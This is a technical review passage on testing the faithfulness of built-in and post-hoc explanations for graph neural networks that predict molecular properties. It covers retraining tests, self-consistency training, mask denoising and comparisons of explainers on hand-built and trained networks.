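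Deleting atoms from a molecule can leave a trace in the features of the atoms that remain. In nitrobenzene, the carbon attached to the nitro group has no hydrogen. Once the group is deleted, this carbon has two neighbours, like the other ring carbons, but if the features include the number of hydrogens, its count is still zero while theirs is one. A new network trained on such molecules could learn that this mismatch marks a deleted group.

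The reverse test has the opposite weakness: it can give a high score to an uninformative explanation. Suppose an extractor marks one carbon in every mutagenic molecule and two carbons in every other molecule. A new network trained on the marked atoms can get every label right by counting them, although the carbons have nothing to do with mutagenicity. Azzolin and colleagues proved that self-explaining networks can produce explanations that encode the label in this general way while predicting as well as possible.

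Some training methods deliberately encode the label in the mask. MEGAN, a self-explaining network introduced by Teufel, Torresi and colleagues (2022), produces separate masks for different kinds of evidence, such as parts of a molecule that raise or lower its solubility. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports that one term in MEGAN's loss trains the network to approximate the answer from the masks alone. A high score for MEGAN on the reverse test would therefore be weak evidence that the marked atoms matter, because the masks should predict the label even without the atoms' features.

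For images, Rong and colleagues reduced the leak by filling each hole with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels. Before this change, they compared two versions of the test, one that deleted the most important pixels first and one that deleted the least important first. The two versions' rankings of explainers had a correlation of −0.01, which rose to 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining then changed the rankings so little that they dropped it, which saved about 99% of the computing time. They called the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias".

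*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD depends on the properties of images. A pixel can be the average of its neighbours, but no atom is halfway between carbon and oxygen. Even for images, the repair is incomplete. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD give blurry masks better scores, even though blurring a mask adds no information about the network.

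### Fine-tuning on random damage

F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids training on the explanations. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the network once, on inputs with a random part removed, and uses that copy to test every explanation. Because the random deletions are unrelated to the label, the copy cannot learn to infer the label from their shape. To test an explanation, the tester deletes random pieces of it or of the rest of the input, but never more than the share removed in fine-tuning, which is 10% of the input by default.

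On the CIFAR-100 images, blanking 10% of the pixels cut the original network's accuracy from 73% to 42%, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73%. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with noisy explanations, the ideal correlation was −1. F-Fidelity reached −0.60, robust fidelity plus scored 0.20, and ROAR scored 0.99, which means it ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order. On text, ordinary fidelity already worked well, so fine-tuning helped little.

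The cap on deletions also helps penalise irrelevant bonds, which ordinary fidelity plus does not. In a molecule with 30 bonds, a cap of 10% limits the tester to three deletions. If the rule is otherwise to delete half the explanation, the tester deletes two bonds from a four-bond explanation but only three from any explanation with six or more. Once the number of deletions is fixed at three, adding irrelevant bonds lowers the score. Zheng and colleagues proved a version of this under idealised assumptions and used it to estimate the size of the correct explanation.

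They did not test F-Fidelity on graphs. Because molecules differ in size, the cap would have to be based on the average molecule size, like the deletion budgets discussed earlier.

The fine-tuned copy is also still a different network from the original. Fine-tuning lowered one image network's accuracy on intact images from 50% to 47% and raised a time-series network's accuracy from 82% to 86%, so the copies did not always make the same predictions as the originals. GSAT may need less adjustment than most networks, because its classifier already trains with randomly dropped bonds. But the dropped bonds are mostly ones with low scores, so the training should include many molecules missing part of the complement but few missing the explanation.

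### Teaching a student network

A different kind of retraining leaves the molecules intact and uses the explanations as extra training targets. In *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Teufel, Torresi and Friederich (2023) trained pairs of identical "student" networks on the same few molecules. One student learned to predict only the labels, while the other also learned to reproduce the explanations. Both then predicted the labels of new molecules without seeing any explanations. If the second student did better, the explanations contained information that helped with the task.

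For the mutagenicity test, they kept only mutagenic molecules that contain a nitro group on a benzene ring, and non-mutagenic ones that do not. Each student trained on ten molecules. The table gives the median gain in accuracy over 25 pairs of students:

| Source of the explanations | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expected explanation (ring and nitro group) | 13 |
| MEGAN | 12 |
| GNNExplainer (post-hoc) | 9 |
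| Gradients (post-hoc) | 7 |
| Random scores | 1 (not significant) |

They also tested MEGAN on AqSolDB, a dataset of about 10,000 molecules with measured solubility in water. MEGAN's explanations reduced the students' median squared error by 0.23. Explanations from a chemical rule of thumb, which marks carbon as lowering solubility and oxygen and nitrogen as raising it, produced no significant gain. MEGAN's masks therefore seem to contain information beyond this rule.

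However, the students were also MEGAN networks, and Teufel and colleagues acknowledge that such students may learn especially well from another MEGAN's explanations. On the mutagenicity data, the expected explanation helped most even though it did not come from a MEGAN, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. The gains also depend on how much training data the students have. On synthetic graphs, the benefit shrank from 12 points with 100 training examples to nothing with 500, when both students were almost perfect.

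The larger limitation is that the students are trained on the true labels, not on the predictions of the network being explained. A plausible but unfaithful mask could therefore help a student a great deal, while a faithful explanation of a network that only counts atoms would teach it no chemistry. Teufel and colleagues call usefulness "largely orthogonal" to faithfulness.

Training the students to predict the network's outputs would bring the method closer to a test of faithfulness. The students would still need to take the final test without explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines a similar method for text, in which a language model uses explanations to predict another model's outputs. It shows that this method can reward uninformative explanations that leak the label.

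## Does a network give the same explanation twice?

A simpler way to use retraining is to leave the molecules intact and train the same design again from a different random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. If two such networks predict equally well but highlight different bonds in nitrobenzene, a chemist can't tell which explanation to act on. A single network can also give inconsistent explanations, which a tester can check by feeding the network its own explanation and seeing whether it selects the same bonds again.

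### Training from another seed

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that explanations vary between seeds across a range of designs and datasets. They released ten trained networks for each of four designs: SMGNN, GSAT, GAT and CAL. GAT uses attention weights as scores and has no conciseness term. CAL is trained so that the unselected part of the graph carries no information about the label.

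Their next paper, *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), measures the disagreement with the structural Hamming distance, which *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) had already applied to post-hoc explainers. In its basic form, this distance counts the edges that appear in only one of the two explanations. If one network marks nitrobenzene's three nitro bonds and two ring bonds, and another marks the nitro bonds and a different ring bond, the distance is 3, even though both explanations include the nitro group.

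Tai and colleagues trace the disagreement to redundant edges, which the explanation includes but the prediction doesn't need. Weak conciseness terms leave these edges in place. For example, under SMGNN's size penalty, raising the score of one ring bond in nitrobenzene from 0 to 1 adds β/9 to the loss, or about 0.001 if β is 0.01. When the bond doesn't affect the prediction, this small increase is the only reason to drop it, so whether it stays may depend on the starting weights.

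A larger β would remove more of these bonds, but developers usually choose β by accuracy on held-out data, and spare bonds may not reduce accuracy. Molecules also differ in how many bonds determine their label, so a β low enough to keep all ten bonds that matter in one molecule may keep seven spare ones in another that needs only three. Tai and colleagues, in their later paper on why self-inconsistency arises, report average bond scores, which indicate how much each of the four designs leaves in. On the Mutagenicity molecules, the average was about 0.2 for SMGNN, 0.44 for GSAT, 0.73 for CAL and 0.89 for GAT.

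The remedy proposed in 2025 is an explanation ensemble, which combines the masks of several networks. If a ring bond scores 0.80 in one network and 0.10 in four others, its average is 0.24, while a nitro bond that scores 0.90 in all five stays at 0.90. Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one.

According to a summary of the 2026 training paper on the website Papernotes, using an ensemble with SMGNN reduced the distance from 16.1 to 8.6 on the benzene task, from 12.7 to 6.2 on Mutagenicity and from 10.4 to 5.0 on the synthetic BA-2Motifs graphs. These figures are second-hand and the summary doesn't explain their scale, so only the relative changes are informative.

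Those reductions, by factors of 1.9 to 2.1, are close to what averaging alone would produce, since averaging five independent errors shrinks their typical size by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, whatever caused them. The rise in SMGNN's AUROC on the benzene task, from 0.84 to 0.91, is better evidence that the ensemble removes irrelevant bonds. But it shows only that the averaged mask matches the benzene ring more closely. It doesn't show a closer match to any network's computation, because none of the five networks made its prediction from that mask.

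### Feeding a network its own explanation

The extractor produces a mask M₁ for the whole molecule G, with a score for each bond. The tester weights each bond by its score and feeds the weighted molecule, G ⊙ M₁, back to the extractor, which produces a second mask, M₂. The self-consistency score is the distance between the two masks, for instance the average absolute difference over the bonds. A score of 0 means that the two masks are identical.

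Here are two invented masks for nitrobenzene:

| Bond | First mask | Second mask | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 0.95 each | 0.95 each | 0 |
| Carbon–nitrogen bond | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| One ring bond next to the nitro group | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Five other ring bonds | 0.10 each | 0.10 each | 0 |

The self-consistency score is (0.05 + 0.40)/9, or 0.05. Most of it comes from one ring bond, a pattern typical of real networks. On BA-2Motifs and three sets of molecules, Tai and colleagues found that the scores of edges in the expected explanation stayed fairly stable, while the scores of other edges changed more.

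To make networks self-consistent, they then froze the message-passing layers after ordinary training and fine-tuned the rest of the extractor and the classifier with an extra loss term, |M₁ − M₂|. According to Papernotes, this cut the difference between SMGNN's two masks on BA-2Motifs from 16.9% to 1.8%. Networks from different seeds also agreed more, with SMGNN's distance falling to 7.2 on the benzene task and 2.5 on Mutagenicity, lower than with an ensemble. This fits the idea that both kinds of disagreement come largely from the same spare edges.

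### Why the second mask differs

In a later paper, Tai and colleagues trace the change to message passing, which makes a bond's score depend on its surroundings. On the first pass, every message travels at full strength. On the second, messages along most of nitrobenzene's ring travel at a tenth of that, so the ring atoms get different vectors and their bonds can get different scores. An extractor like GISST's, which scores bonds from the atoms' raw features, would not have this problem when only bonds are masked.

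This explains why scores can change but not why some stay the same. Tai and colleagues propose that training gives some edges a stable signal for a high score and others a stable signal for a low one. The remaining edges get neither, so their scores depend on their surroundings. As the conciseness term tightens, more of the irrelevant edges should get a low-score signal. If it becomes too tight, even important edges should lose their signals and predictions should get worse.

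To test this, they trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with different values of β and compared each edge's change in score with the average change among its neighbours. With a weak conciseness term, irrelevant edges tended to change along with their neighbours, while important edges were less sensitive. Accuracy was around 95% to 97%. At β = 0.5, important edges were much more sensitive and accuracy fell to about 93%. At β = 1, important edges could be more sensitive than irrelevant ones, and accuracy was 81%.

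These results fit the hypothesis, but there is a simpler explanation for the stable edges. The edges of a planted motif are next to one another. If they all score close to 1, the messages between them and their vectors barely change on the second pass. The edges could therefore keep one another stable without a separate signal. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the signals from behaviour and have no causal proof of them.

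### Reducing the scores of unstable bonds

Self-denoising uses the change between the masks to correct the first one, without retraining. For a bond with scores m₁ and m₂, the corrected score is

max( 0, (1 − η |m₁ − m₂|) × m₁ )

where η sets the strength of the correction. In the nitrobenzene example, the ring bond initially outranks the carbon–nitrogen bond, 0.80 to 0.70. With η = 1, the corrected scores are

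ring bond: (1 − 0.40) × 0.80 = 0.48

carbon–nitrogen bond: (1 − 0.05) × 0.70 = 0.665

The order is now reversed. Any η above about 0.35 would reverse it, but a very large value would also suppress important bonds that are slightly unstable. To choose η, Tai and colleagues fine-tune only the classifier on the corrected masks for ten passes through the data, then compare accuracy on held-out molecules. They report that values of 0.5 or 1 usually work well. The correction takes one extra run of the network and adds 4% to 6% to the computing time.

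The next table compares ordinary networks with self-denoising and self-consistency training on two sets of molecules, averaged over ten seeds. "Labels changed" is the percentage of predictions that change when the network receives the molecule weighted by its explanation.

| Molecules | Network | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: denoised | AUROC: trained for consistency | Labels changed: ordinary | Labels changed: denoised | Labels changed: trained for consistency |
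|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | GAT | 0.835 | 0.874 | 0.851 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| | CAL | 0.776 | 0.791 | 0.887 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| | SMGNN | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| | GSAT | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Mutagenicity | GAT | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.818 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| | CAL | 0.964 | 0.969 | 0.965 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| | SMGNN | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
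| | GSAT | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Denoising raised AUROC in every row, by up to 0.039. It also raised AUROC on 3MR, where the task is to detect rings of three atoms; SMGNN's rose from 0.970 to 0.986. Denoising before averaging several networks' masks also worked better than averaging alone, so the two methods seem to correct partly different errors.

The evidence for faithfulness is weaker. Denoising reduced the share of changed labels in five rows and increased it in two. Tai and colleagues argue that masks with many unnecessary bonds score better on this measure. They consider AUROC more suitable here because earlier work had checked that the expected explanations match the networks' reasons on these datasets. But correcting a mask can move it closer to the expected explanation and further from what the classifier received.

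Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, use repetition more aggressively. They feed GSAT's mask back several times and multiply the scores from each pass. A bond that scores 0.80 every time falls to 0.64 after two passes and 0.51 after three, so the method lowers even a stable bond's score unless that score is 1.

This raised the AUROC of one GSAT network from 0.72 to 0.80 on the synthetic, strongly biased Spurious-Motif graphs but left its accuracy at 44%. On molecules, the same kind of network's score for ranking positive compounds above negative ones fell from 74 to 68 out of 100 on BACE and from 63 to 57 on BBBP. Cai and colleagues also report a rise from 78 to 97 on MolHIV, but this may come from a change of metric. Only about 3.5% of the MolHIV molecules are active, so a network that always predicted "inactive"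 would have an accuracy of about 97%.

### What stability says about faithfulness

An unstable explanation is suspect because it leaves out something that affected its scores. In the example, the ring bond scored 0.80 only while the rest of the ring was at full strength, yet the explanation marks most of the ring as unimportant. *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also treats stability under small changes as part of faithfulness, though it covers networks that label single nodes.

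Still, the classifier used the first mask. It received the ring bond at 80% strength, so a drawing that shows the bond at 48% is inaccurate. The corrected mask describes the computation only if the network predicts again from it. The second pass may also be unreliable, because a molecule with most of its bonds weakened can be out of distribution for the extractor.

On their web page for the training paper, Tai and colleagues write that faithfulness implies self-consistency. By faithfulness they mean that the network makes the same prediction from the explanation as from the whole molecule. This implication can fail, because the second mask might drop a bond that the classifier ignores, which would change the mask but not the prediction. The reverse implication does hold. If M₂ equals M₁, the classifier g receives the same input both times, so the network f must give the same output:

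f(G ⊙ M₁) = g(G ⊙ M₂) = g(G ⊙ M₁) = f(G)

Training for self-consistency should therefore reduce the number of changed labels, and it had the lowest figure in all eight rows of the table. But this is a narrow form of sufficiency because it covers only one alteration of the molecule, and a soft mask may leave the supposedly irrelevant bonds at half strength.

A mask can be perfectly consistent but useless because it gives every bond the same score. If every bond scores 1, the weighted molecule is identical to the original and the second mask must match the first. GAT came very close to this on Mutagenicity. After self-consistency training, no labels changed, but the average bond score was 0.9999 and AUROC had fallen from 0.917 to 0.818. The extra loss term rewards matching scores, whether high or low. Adding a size penalty lowered the average score to about 0.10 and raised AUROC to 0.983.

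A short, stable explanation can also be false. An extractor could mark one ring carbon whenever it detects a nitro group, and mark the same carbon again when given only that atom. This explanation would be degenerate because it encodes the label but omits the nitro group, and repeating the extraction would not reveal the problem.

Networks trained from different seeds can give different explanations without either being wrong. In the earlier example where a nitro group and a bromine atom predict the label equally well, one network may learn to detect the nitro group and another the bromine. Their masks for 1-bromo-4-nitrobenzene then share no bonds, yet both are faithful and neither includes an unnecessary bond. Averaging the masks would give the nitro group and the bromine about half their original scores, which wouldn't describe either network.

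Two networks that share a rule can also highlight different bonds. Azzolin and colleagues note in the paper that introduced SMGNN that several minimal explanations can exist for the same prediction. If one nitrogen–oxygen bond is enough for the label "mutagenic", either of the two in nitrobenzene is a minimal explanation, and the seed may determine which one the extractor shows. Degenerate explanations can differ even more. Azzolin and colleagues proved that two perfectly accurate networks can swap them, so that one network's mark for a positive label is the other's mark for a negative label.

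A chemist with two conflicting masks can test each one on the network that produced it. In the bromine example, if both masks are accurate, replacing the bromine with hydrogen should change only the second network's prediction, and removing the nitro group should change only the first's. If the two networks' predictions instead change in the same way after each edit, the networks probably use the same evidence, and at least one of the masks is misleading.

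## Are post-hoc explainers more faithful to the same network?

A chemist who doubts a built-in mask can run a post-hoc explainer on the network that produced it. If the two explanations disagree, which one to trust depends on how the explainer works and how well it performs when the correct explanation is known.

### What the explainers compute

GNNExplainer searches for a mask for one molecule at a time while the network's weights stay fixed. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, describe the sum that most versions minimise:

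prediction loss + α × sum of the scores + β × average entropy of the scores

The prediction loss is small when the network gives the masked molecule the same label it gives the whole molecule. The formula resembles SMGNN's training loss, except that only the mask can change.

He and colleagues showed that this search tends to follow the sign of each bond's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the bond's weight increases. A bond's score moves towards 1 if strengthening the bond always makes the predicted label more likely, and towards 0 if strengthening it always makes the label less likely. The size penalty also pushes irrelevant bonds towards 0, so evidence against the label looks the same as no evidence. Suppose a group on nitrobenzene's ring makes the network less confident that the compound is mutagenic. GNNExplainer would leave that group unmarked, although a chemist designing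 a safer compound would want to know about it. Running the explainer again with "not mutagenic" as the target label could reveal it.

PGExplainer trains a small neural network to predict the mask. For each bond, this network takes the two atoms' vectors from the original network's last message-passing layer and outputs a score. It learns from many molecules and can then score new ones without a fresh search. GSAT's extractor computes its scores in almost the same way. The main difference is that GSAT trains the extractor and the classifier together, while PGExplainer leaves the original network unchanged.

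Integrated Gradients doesn't train anything. It starts from a blank input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way. The score of input feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f( x′ + α(x − x′) )/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the real molecule). Suppose a network adds up the features of nitrobenzene's two oxygens, each equal to 1, and caps the result at 1. At the real molecule the sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change to either oxygen has no effect and both gradients are zero. On the path from the blank input, the sum is 2α and the output rises until α reaches 0.5. Each oxygen's gradient is 1 on that half of the path and 0 on the rest, so each gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the total change in the output. Deleting one oxygen would have revealed nothing, because the other is enough to reach the cap.

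The blank input is a weak point because a molecule made of blank atoms is itself out of distribution. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues kept each molecule's structure but set every atom and bond to "unspecified". They added these blank molecules to the training data with random labels to teach the network to give them a neutral prediction.

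A post-hoc explainer can find influences on the prediction that a built-in mask leaves out, because it can treat the extractor and the classifier as a single function. If the nitro group affects which ring bonds the extractor selects, changing the nitro group's features changes the final output, and Integrated Gradients can attribute part of the prediction to those atoms. It can also give negative scores to atoms that count against the label. GNNExplainer can detect the extractor's dependence on the nitro group too, if its mask covers the input to the whole network. PGExplainer seems less likely to add anything to GSAT's mask, because it scores bonds from the same kind of vectors.

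### Comparisons between different networks

Most published comparisons run a post-hoc explainer on an ordinary network and compare the result with the mask of a separately trained self-explaining network. The two networks may have learned different rules, so a difference in scores could come from either the networks or the explanations. These comparisons therefore don't test whether a post-hoc explainer describes a self-explaining network better than the network's own mask does.

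Miao and colleagues' evaluation of GSAT is of this kind. For each of ten runs, they trained a new ordinary network and applied three post-hoc explainers to it. The third, GraphMask, learns which messages inside a network it can drop. The table gives the mean AUROC against the expected explanation, with the standard deviation. The Spurious-Motif column is for the strongly biased version:

| Method | BA-2Motifs (synthetic) | MUTAG (molecules) | MNIST-75sp (images) | Spurious-Motif (synthetic) |
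|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.02 |
| PGExplainer | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.61 ± 0.17 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.03 |
| GraphMask | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.07 |
| GSAT's own mask | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

GSAT leads PGExplainer by 0.39 on MUTAG, but part of that lead depends on which ordinary network the explainers receive. PGExplainer scored 0.61 here, whereas its inventors had reported 0.87 with a selected network, which would cut the lead to 0.12. GNNExplainer scored 0.73 in that earlier report.

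The Spurious-Motif column shows why the choice of network matters. The ordinary network classified only 39% of those graphs correctly, and guessing would get 33%. It had barely learned to use the motif, so a faithful explanation of its predictions would often highlight other parts of the graph. A low score for GNNExplainer is therefore not evidence that its explanations were unfaithful to this network.

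Miao and colleagues also argue that post-hoc explainers are worse in principle. An ordinary network trains on whole molecules, so it may handle a fragment poorly, even one that contains everything needed to predict the label. GSAT trains its classifier on partly deleted molecules, so the classifier can adapt to them. This is a good reason to expect GSAT to find the group responsible for a label. But a post-hoc explainer is meant to describe a network that already exists. If that network responds badly to the correct fragment, adapting it to the fragment produces a different network from the one the chemist wanted explained.

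In their training curves on MUTAG, PGExplainer and GraphMask matched the expected groups well after five to ten passes through the data. With further training, the ordinary network predicted the labels better from their masks, but the masks matched the expected groups much less. Miao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the explainers found patterns that happened to separate the training molecules. Another possibility is that the network doesn't rely on the expected groups alone, and the later masks describe it better than the early ones. AUROC can't distinguish these possibilities. A chemist without an expected explanation would not know when to stop the training.

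One version of GSAT fine-tunes an ordinary trained network, which brings the comparison closer to fair. This version had an AUROC of 0.98 on MUTAG. But fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so GSAT's masks describe the fine-tuned network rather than the one the post-hoc explainers received.

In their retraining test, Amara and colleagues applied GSAT's masks to ordinary networks, so the test shows whether the masks capture information in the data, not whether GSAT used it.

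### Comparisons on the same network

Few studies compare post-hoc and built-in explanations on the same molecular network, and most of those use attention weights as the built-in explanation rather than masks trained to serve as explanations. In a graph attention network (GAT), each atom averages the messages from its neighbours using attention weights that add up to 1.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues compared GAT's attention weights with several gradient methods. Their tasks included detecting benzene rings, and pairs such as fluorine and a carbonyl group, in real molecules. They trained networks with 195 combinations of settings for each design and analysed the most accurate tenth, all of which scored above 95%. Integrated Gradients and CAM (class activation mapping) performed best across tasks and network designs, measured by AUROC against the correct atoms. CAM multiplies each atom's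 final vector by the weights that turn the summed vectors into a prediction. The lead was statistically significant in 90% of pairwise comparisons, but these pool several network designs, so they don't show how attention compares with gradients within GAT alone.

Attention weights are at a disadvantage in such a test because each atom's weights must add up to 1 across its neighbours. Each oxygen in nitrobenzene's nitro group has only one neighbour, the nitrogen. If atoms don't attend to themselves, the oxygen gives the nitrogen a weight of 1, whatever the network has learned. The nitrogen divides the same total among three neighbours. A high or low weight may therefore reflect the number of neighbours more than their importance. GSAT's scores don't have to add up to 1, so poor results for GAT's attention don't imply poor results for GSAT.

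An attention-based explanation can also fail because of how it combines the weights, even if the weights contain the right information. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues averaged the weights over layers, but *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) argues that this average is not enough to interpret a network. An oxygen's message to the ring passes through the nitrogen first, so its strength depends on the product of the weights along the route. If a bond has a weight of 0.9 in one layer and 0.1 in the next, the average is 0.5, but a message that depends on both weights is scaled by 0.09.

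*GLAMOUR* (2021) also compares explanations of a single network, here for macromolecules, with a node for each building block instead of each atom. It explains the predictions of AttentiveFP, a network with attention, using attention weights, Integrated Gradients and gradients multiplied by the input. The study compares how consistent the resulting scores are, which alone doesn't establish faithfulness, and uses Integrated Gradients for the rest of its analysis.

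B-XAIC supplies half of the comparison that would be most informative. Proszewska and colleagues ran post-hoc explainers on both an ordinary GIN and a self-explaining ProtGNN with GIN inside it. The AUROC columns give the match with the correct atoms or bonds, and the last two columns give the share of motif-free molecules in which no score was an outlier. All figures are averages over seven tasks for atoms and four for bonds:

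| Explainer | Scores given to | AUROC: GIN | AUROC: ProtGNN | No outliers: GIN | No outliers: ProtGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | atoms | 0.85 | 0.82 | 39% | 44% |
| Integrated Gradients | bonds | 0.70 | 0.70 | 32% | 49% |
| GNNExplainer | atoms | 0.67 | 0.64 | 68% | 74% |
| GNNExplainer | bonds | 0.59 | 0.54 | 56% | 80% |
| PGExplainer | bonds | 0.72 | 0.62 | 2% | 16% |

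Integrated Gradients located the motifs about as well in ProtGNN, the self-explaining network, as in the ordinary one, even though ProtGNN was less accurate on most tasks. PGExplainer did worse on ProtGNN. Without scores for ProtGNN's own prototypes, we can't tell whether any of these explainers improved on them.

The missing experiment would be simple for a network like GSAT. A tester could delete the three bonds ranked highest by GSAT's own mask from one copy of a molecule and the three ranked highest by Integrated Gradients from another, then compare the changes in GSAT's prediction. The tester would also have to decide whether to apply Integrated Gradients to the whole network or only to the classifier. Applying it only to the classifier would show which of the weighted atoms and bonds the classifier responds to, but not why the extractor weighted them that way.

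### Networks with known rules

A post-hoc explainer should give the right answer for networks whose rules are known before it is used to settle such a dispute. Matuszek and colleagues built WOMBAT to test this. It consists of 14 graph networks with hand-set weights, and each network detects one chemical motif.

Each message is the product of three terms, one for the sending atom, one for the receiving atom and one for the bond. It is zero unless all three fit the pattern. Negative constants then let the network count neighbours, since the sum of the messages has to exceed the constant before an atom's number becomes positive. The network for a pattern found in aldehydes needs only one layer. It gives each atom two numbers:

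- The first is positive if the atom is a carbon with exactly one hydrogen and a double bond to an oxygen.
- The second is positive if the atom is a carbon with exactly one hydrogen and a single bond to another atom.

The network detects the motif if any atom has both. The network for the largest motif needs seven layers.

Matuszek and colleagues tested the networks on millions of molecules from PubChem, a public chemical database, including more than five million without the motif for each network. They found no errors, though this is not a mathematical proof. They also proved that, if a network follows its rule exactly, deleting the atoms of every copy of the motif flips the prediction, and keeping only those atoms preserves it. The expected explanation is therefore faithful as well as plausible. Nobody can guarantee this for a trained network.

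They tested each network with two readouts. The maximum readout takes the highest value of any atom, so its output can exceed 1. The yes/no readout combines all atoms and gives exactly 1 if the motif is present and 0 if it is not. The table shows the mean AUROC over the 14 motifs for each readout. The last column is for a separate hand-set network, discussed below, that looks for both fluorine and a carbonyl group:

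| Explainer | Maximum readout | Yes/no readout | Fluorine and carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Input × gradient | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| SubgraphX | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| PGExplainer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Shapley value sampling estimates each atom's average effect from random combinations of atoms, and SubgraphX searches for one influential connected fragment. Both are slow, so Matuszek and colleagues tested them on at most 100 molecules with each motif, compared with up to 10,000 for the other methods.

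With the yes/no readout, Integrated Gradients was the best method. For 11 of the 14 motifs, it ranked every relevant atom above every irrelevant one in every molecule. With the maximum readout, it did so for only one motif, and Shapley value sampling had a slightly higher average. The maximum readout causes trouble when a molecule contains several copies of the motif, because only one copy sets the maximum and receives the gradient. With the yes/no readout, however, plain gradients are all zero at the real molecule, because the output is flat at 1 once the motif is present, as in the oxygen example.

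GNNExplainer and PGExplainer each scored exactly 0.5 on 13 motifs and did well only on the aldehyde pattern. Poor settings don't seem to explain GNNExplainer's failure, because Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings on a single molecule with another small motif, and none gave a correct explanation. The analysis by He and colleagues suggests a possible reason. GNNExplainer needs gradients, and a half-strength mask may weaken the messages so much that the output stays at zero and the gradient is zero too.

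PGExplainer scores a bond from the final-layer vectors of the two atoms it connects, and in most of these networks only a few atoms have a non-zero final vector. A bond inside the motif and a bond outside it can therefore both connect two atoms with zero vectors, and PGExplainer must then give them the same score. GSAT's extractor also scores bonds from final vectors, but joint training can shape those vectors to keep such bonds distinguishable, so this result doesn't show that GSAT has the same defect.

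### When the best explainer is wrong

Integrated Gradients also made mistakes, with an imperfect ranking in 15% of molecules for one motif. The motif includes a nitrogen with two ethyl groups. In the case Matuszek and colleagues traced, the nitrogen also has a methyl group outside the motif. The network has separate routes for nitrogens with three and four carbon neighbours, so the prediction is the same with or without the methyl group. Integrated Gradients still scored the methyl carbon above two atoms of the motif.

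The error comes from the path between the blank input and the real molecule. At a point α on the path, each of the four carbon neighbours sends the nitrogen a message of strength α³, and the network subtracts 3 from the total, giving 4α³ − 3. This is positive only when α exceeds about 0.91. Just above that point, strengthening the methyl carbon helps the signal get through, which raises the network's output. Integrated Gradients therefore attributed importance to the carbon because of its effect on inputs made of atoms at 97% strength, which are not molecules. Deletion tests have the same weakness.

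Explanations can also change when the network's rule stays the same. Matuszek and colleagues rewrote the aldehyde network in three ways and checked each version on a million molecules. In the first version, the last layer marks only the aldehyde carbon, and PGExplainer's explanations were always perfect. In the second, the last layer passes that signal to the carbon's neighbours, and only 5% were perfect. In the third, extra layers repeatedly pass redundant messages between neighbouring atoms, and the share of perfect explanations from Integrated Gradients fell from 100% to 8%, although the mean AUROC was still 0.97. The same atoms determine the prediction in all these networks, so the differences arise because the explainers' results depend on how each network is built.

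The fluorine and carbonyl network uses a more conventional design, with a standard layer called GINEConv. Every explainer did poorly on it, and only three of 9,999 Saliency explanations were perfect. One reason is that the network represents oxygen as a vector of zeros, the same as a blank atom. Replacing a blank atom with oxygen therefore changes nothing, so Integrated Gradients gives the oxygen no credit even though the network needs it to detect the carbonyl group. GNNExplainer matched Integrated Gradients on this network but scored near chance on the others.

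These networks are unusual and hand-built, and none is self-explaining. Matuszek and colleagues also left out motifs with rings, because ordinary message passing can't reliably detect them. They say that WOMBAT can't show how common these failures are in trained networks, and they warn against using it mainly to rank explainers. PGExplainer, for example, was near chance on WOMBAT but had the highest AUROC of any explainer for bonds on B-XAIC's trained GIN.

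A disagreement between Integrated Gradients and a built-in mask is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the mask is wrong. If Integrated Gradients gives a high score to a bromine atom that GSAT's mask leaves out, the chemist can replace the bromine with hydrogen and run GSAT again. A large change in the prediction would show that the mask omitted something the network depends on. If the prediction did not change, that would count against Integrated Gradients, unless another part of the molecule supplies the same evidence.

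## How can the rest of the molecule influence the prediction unseen?

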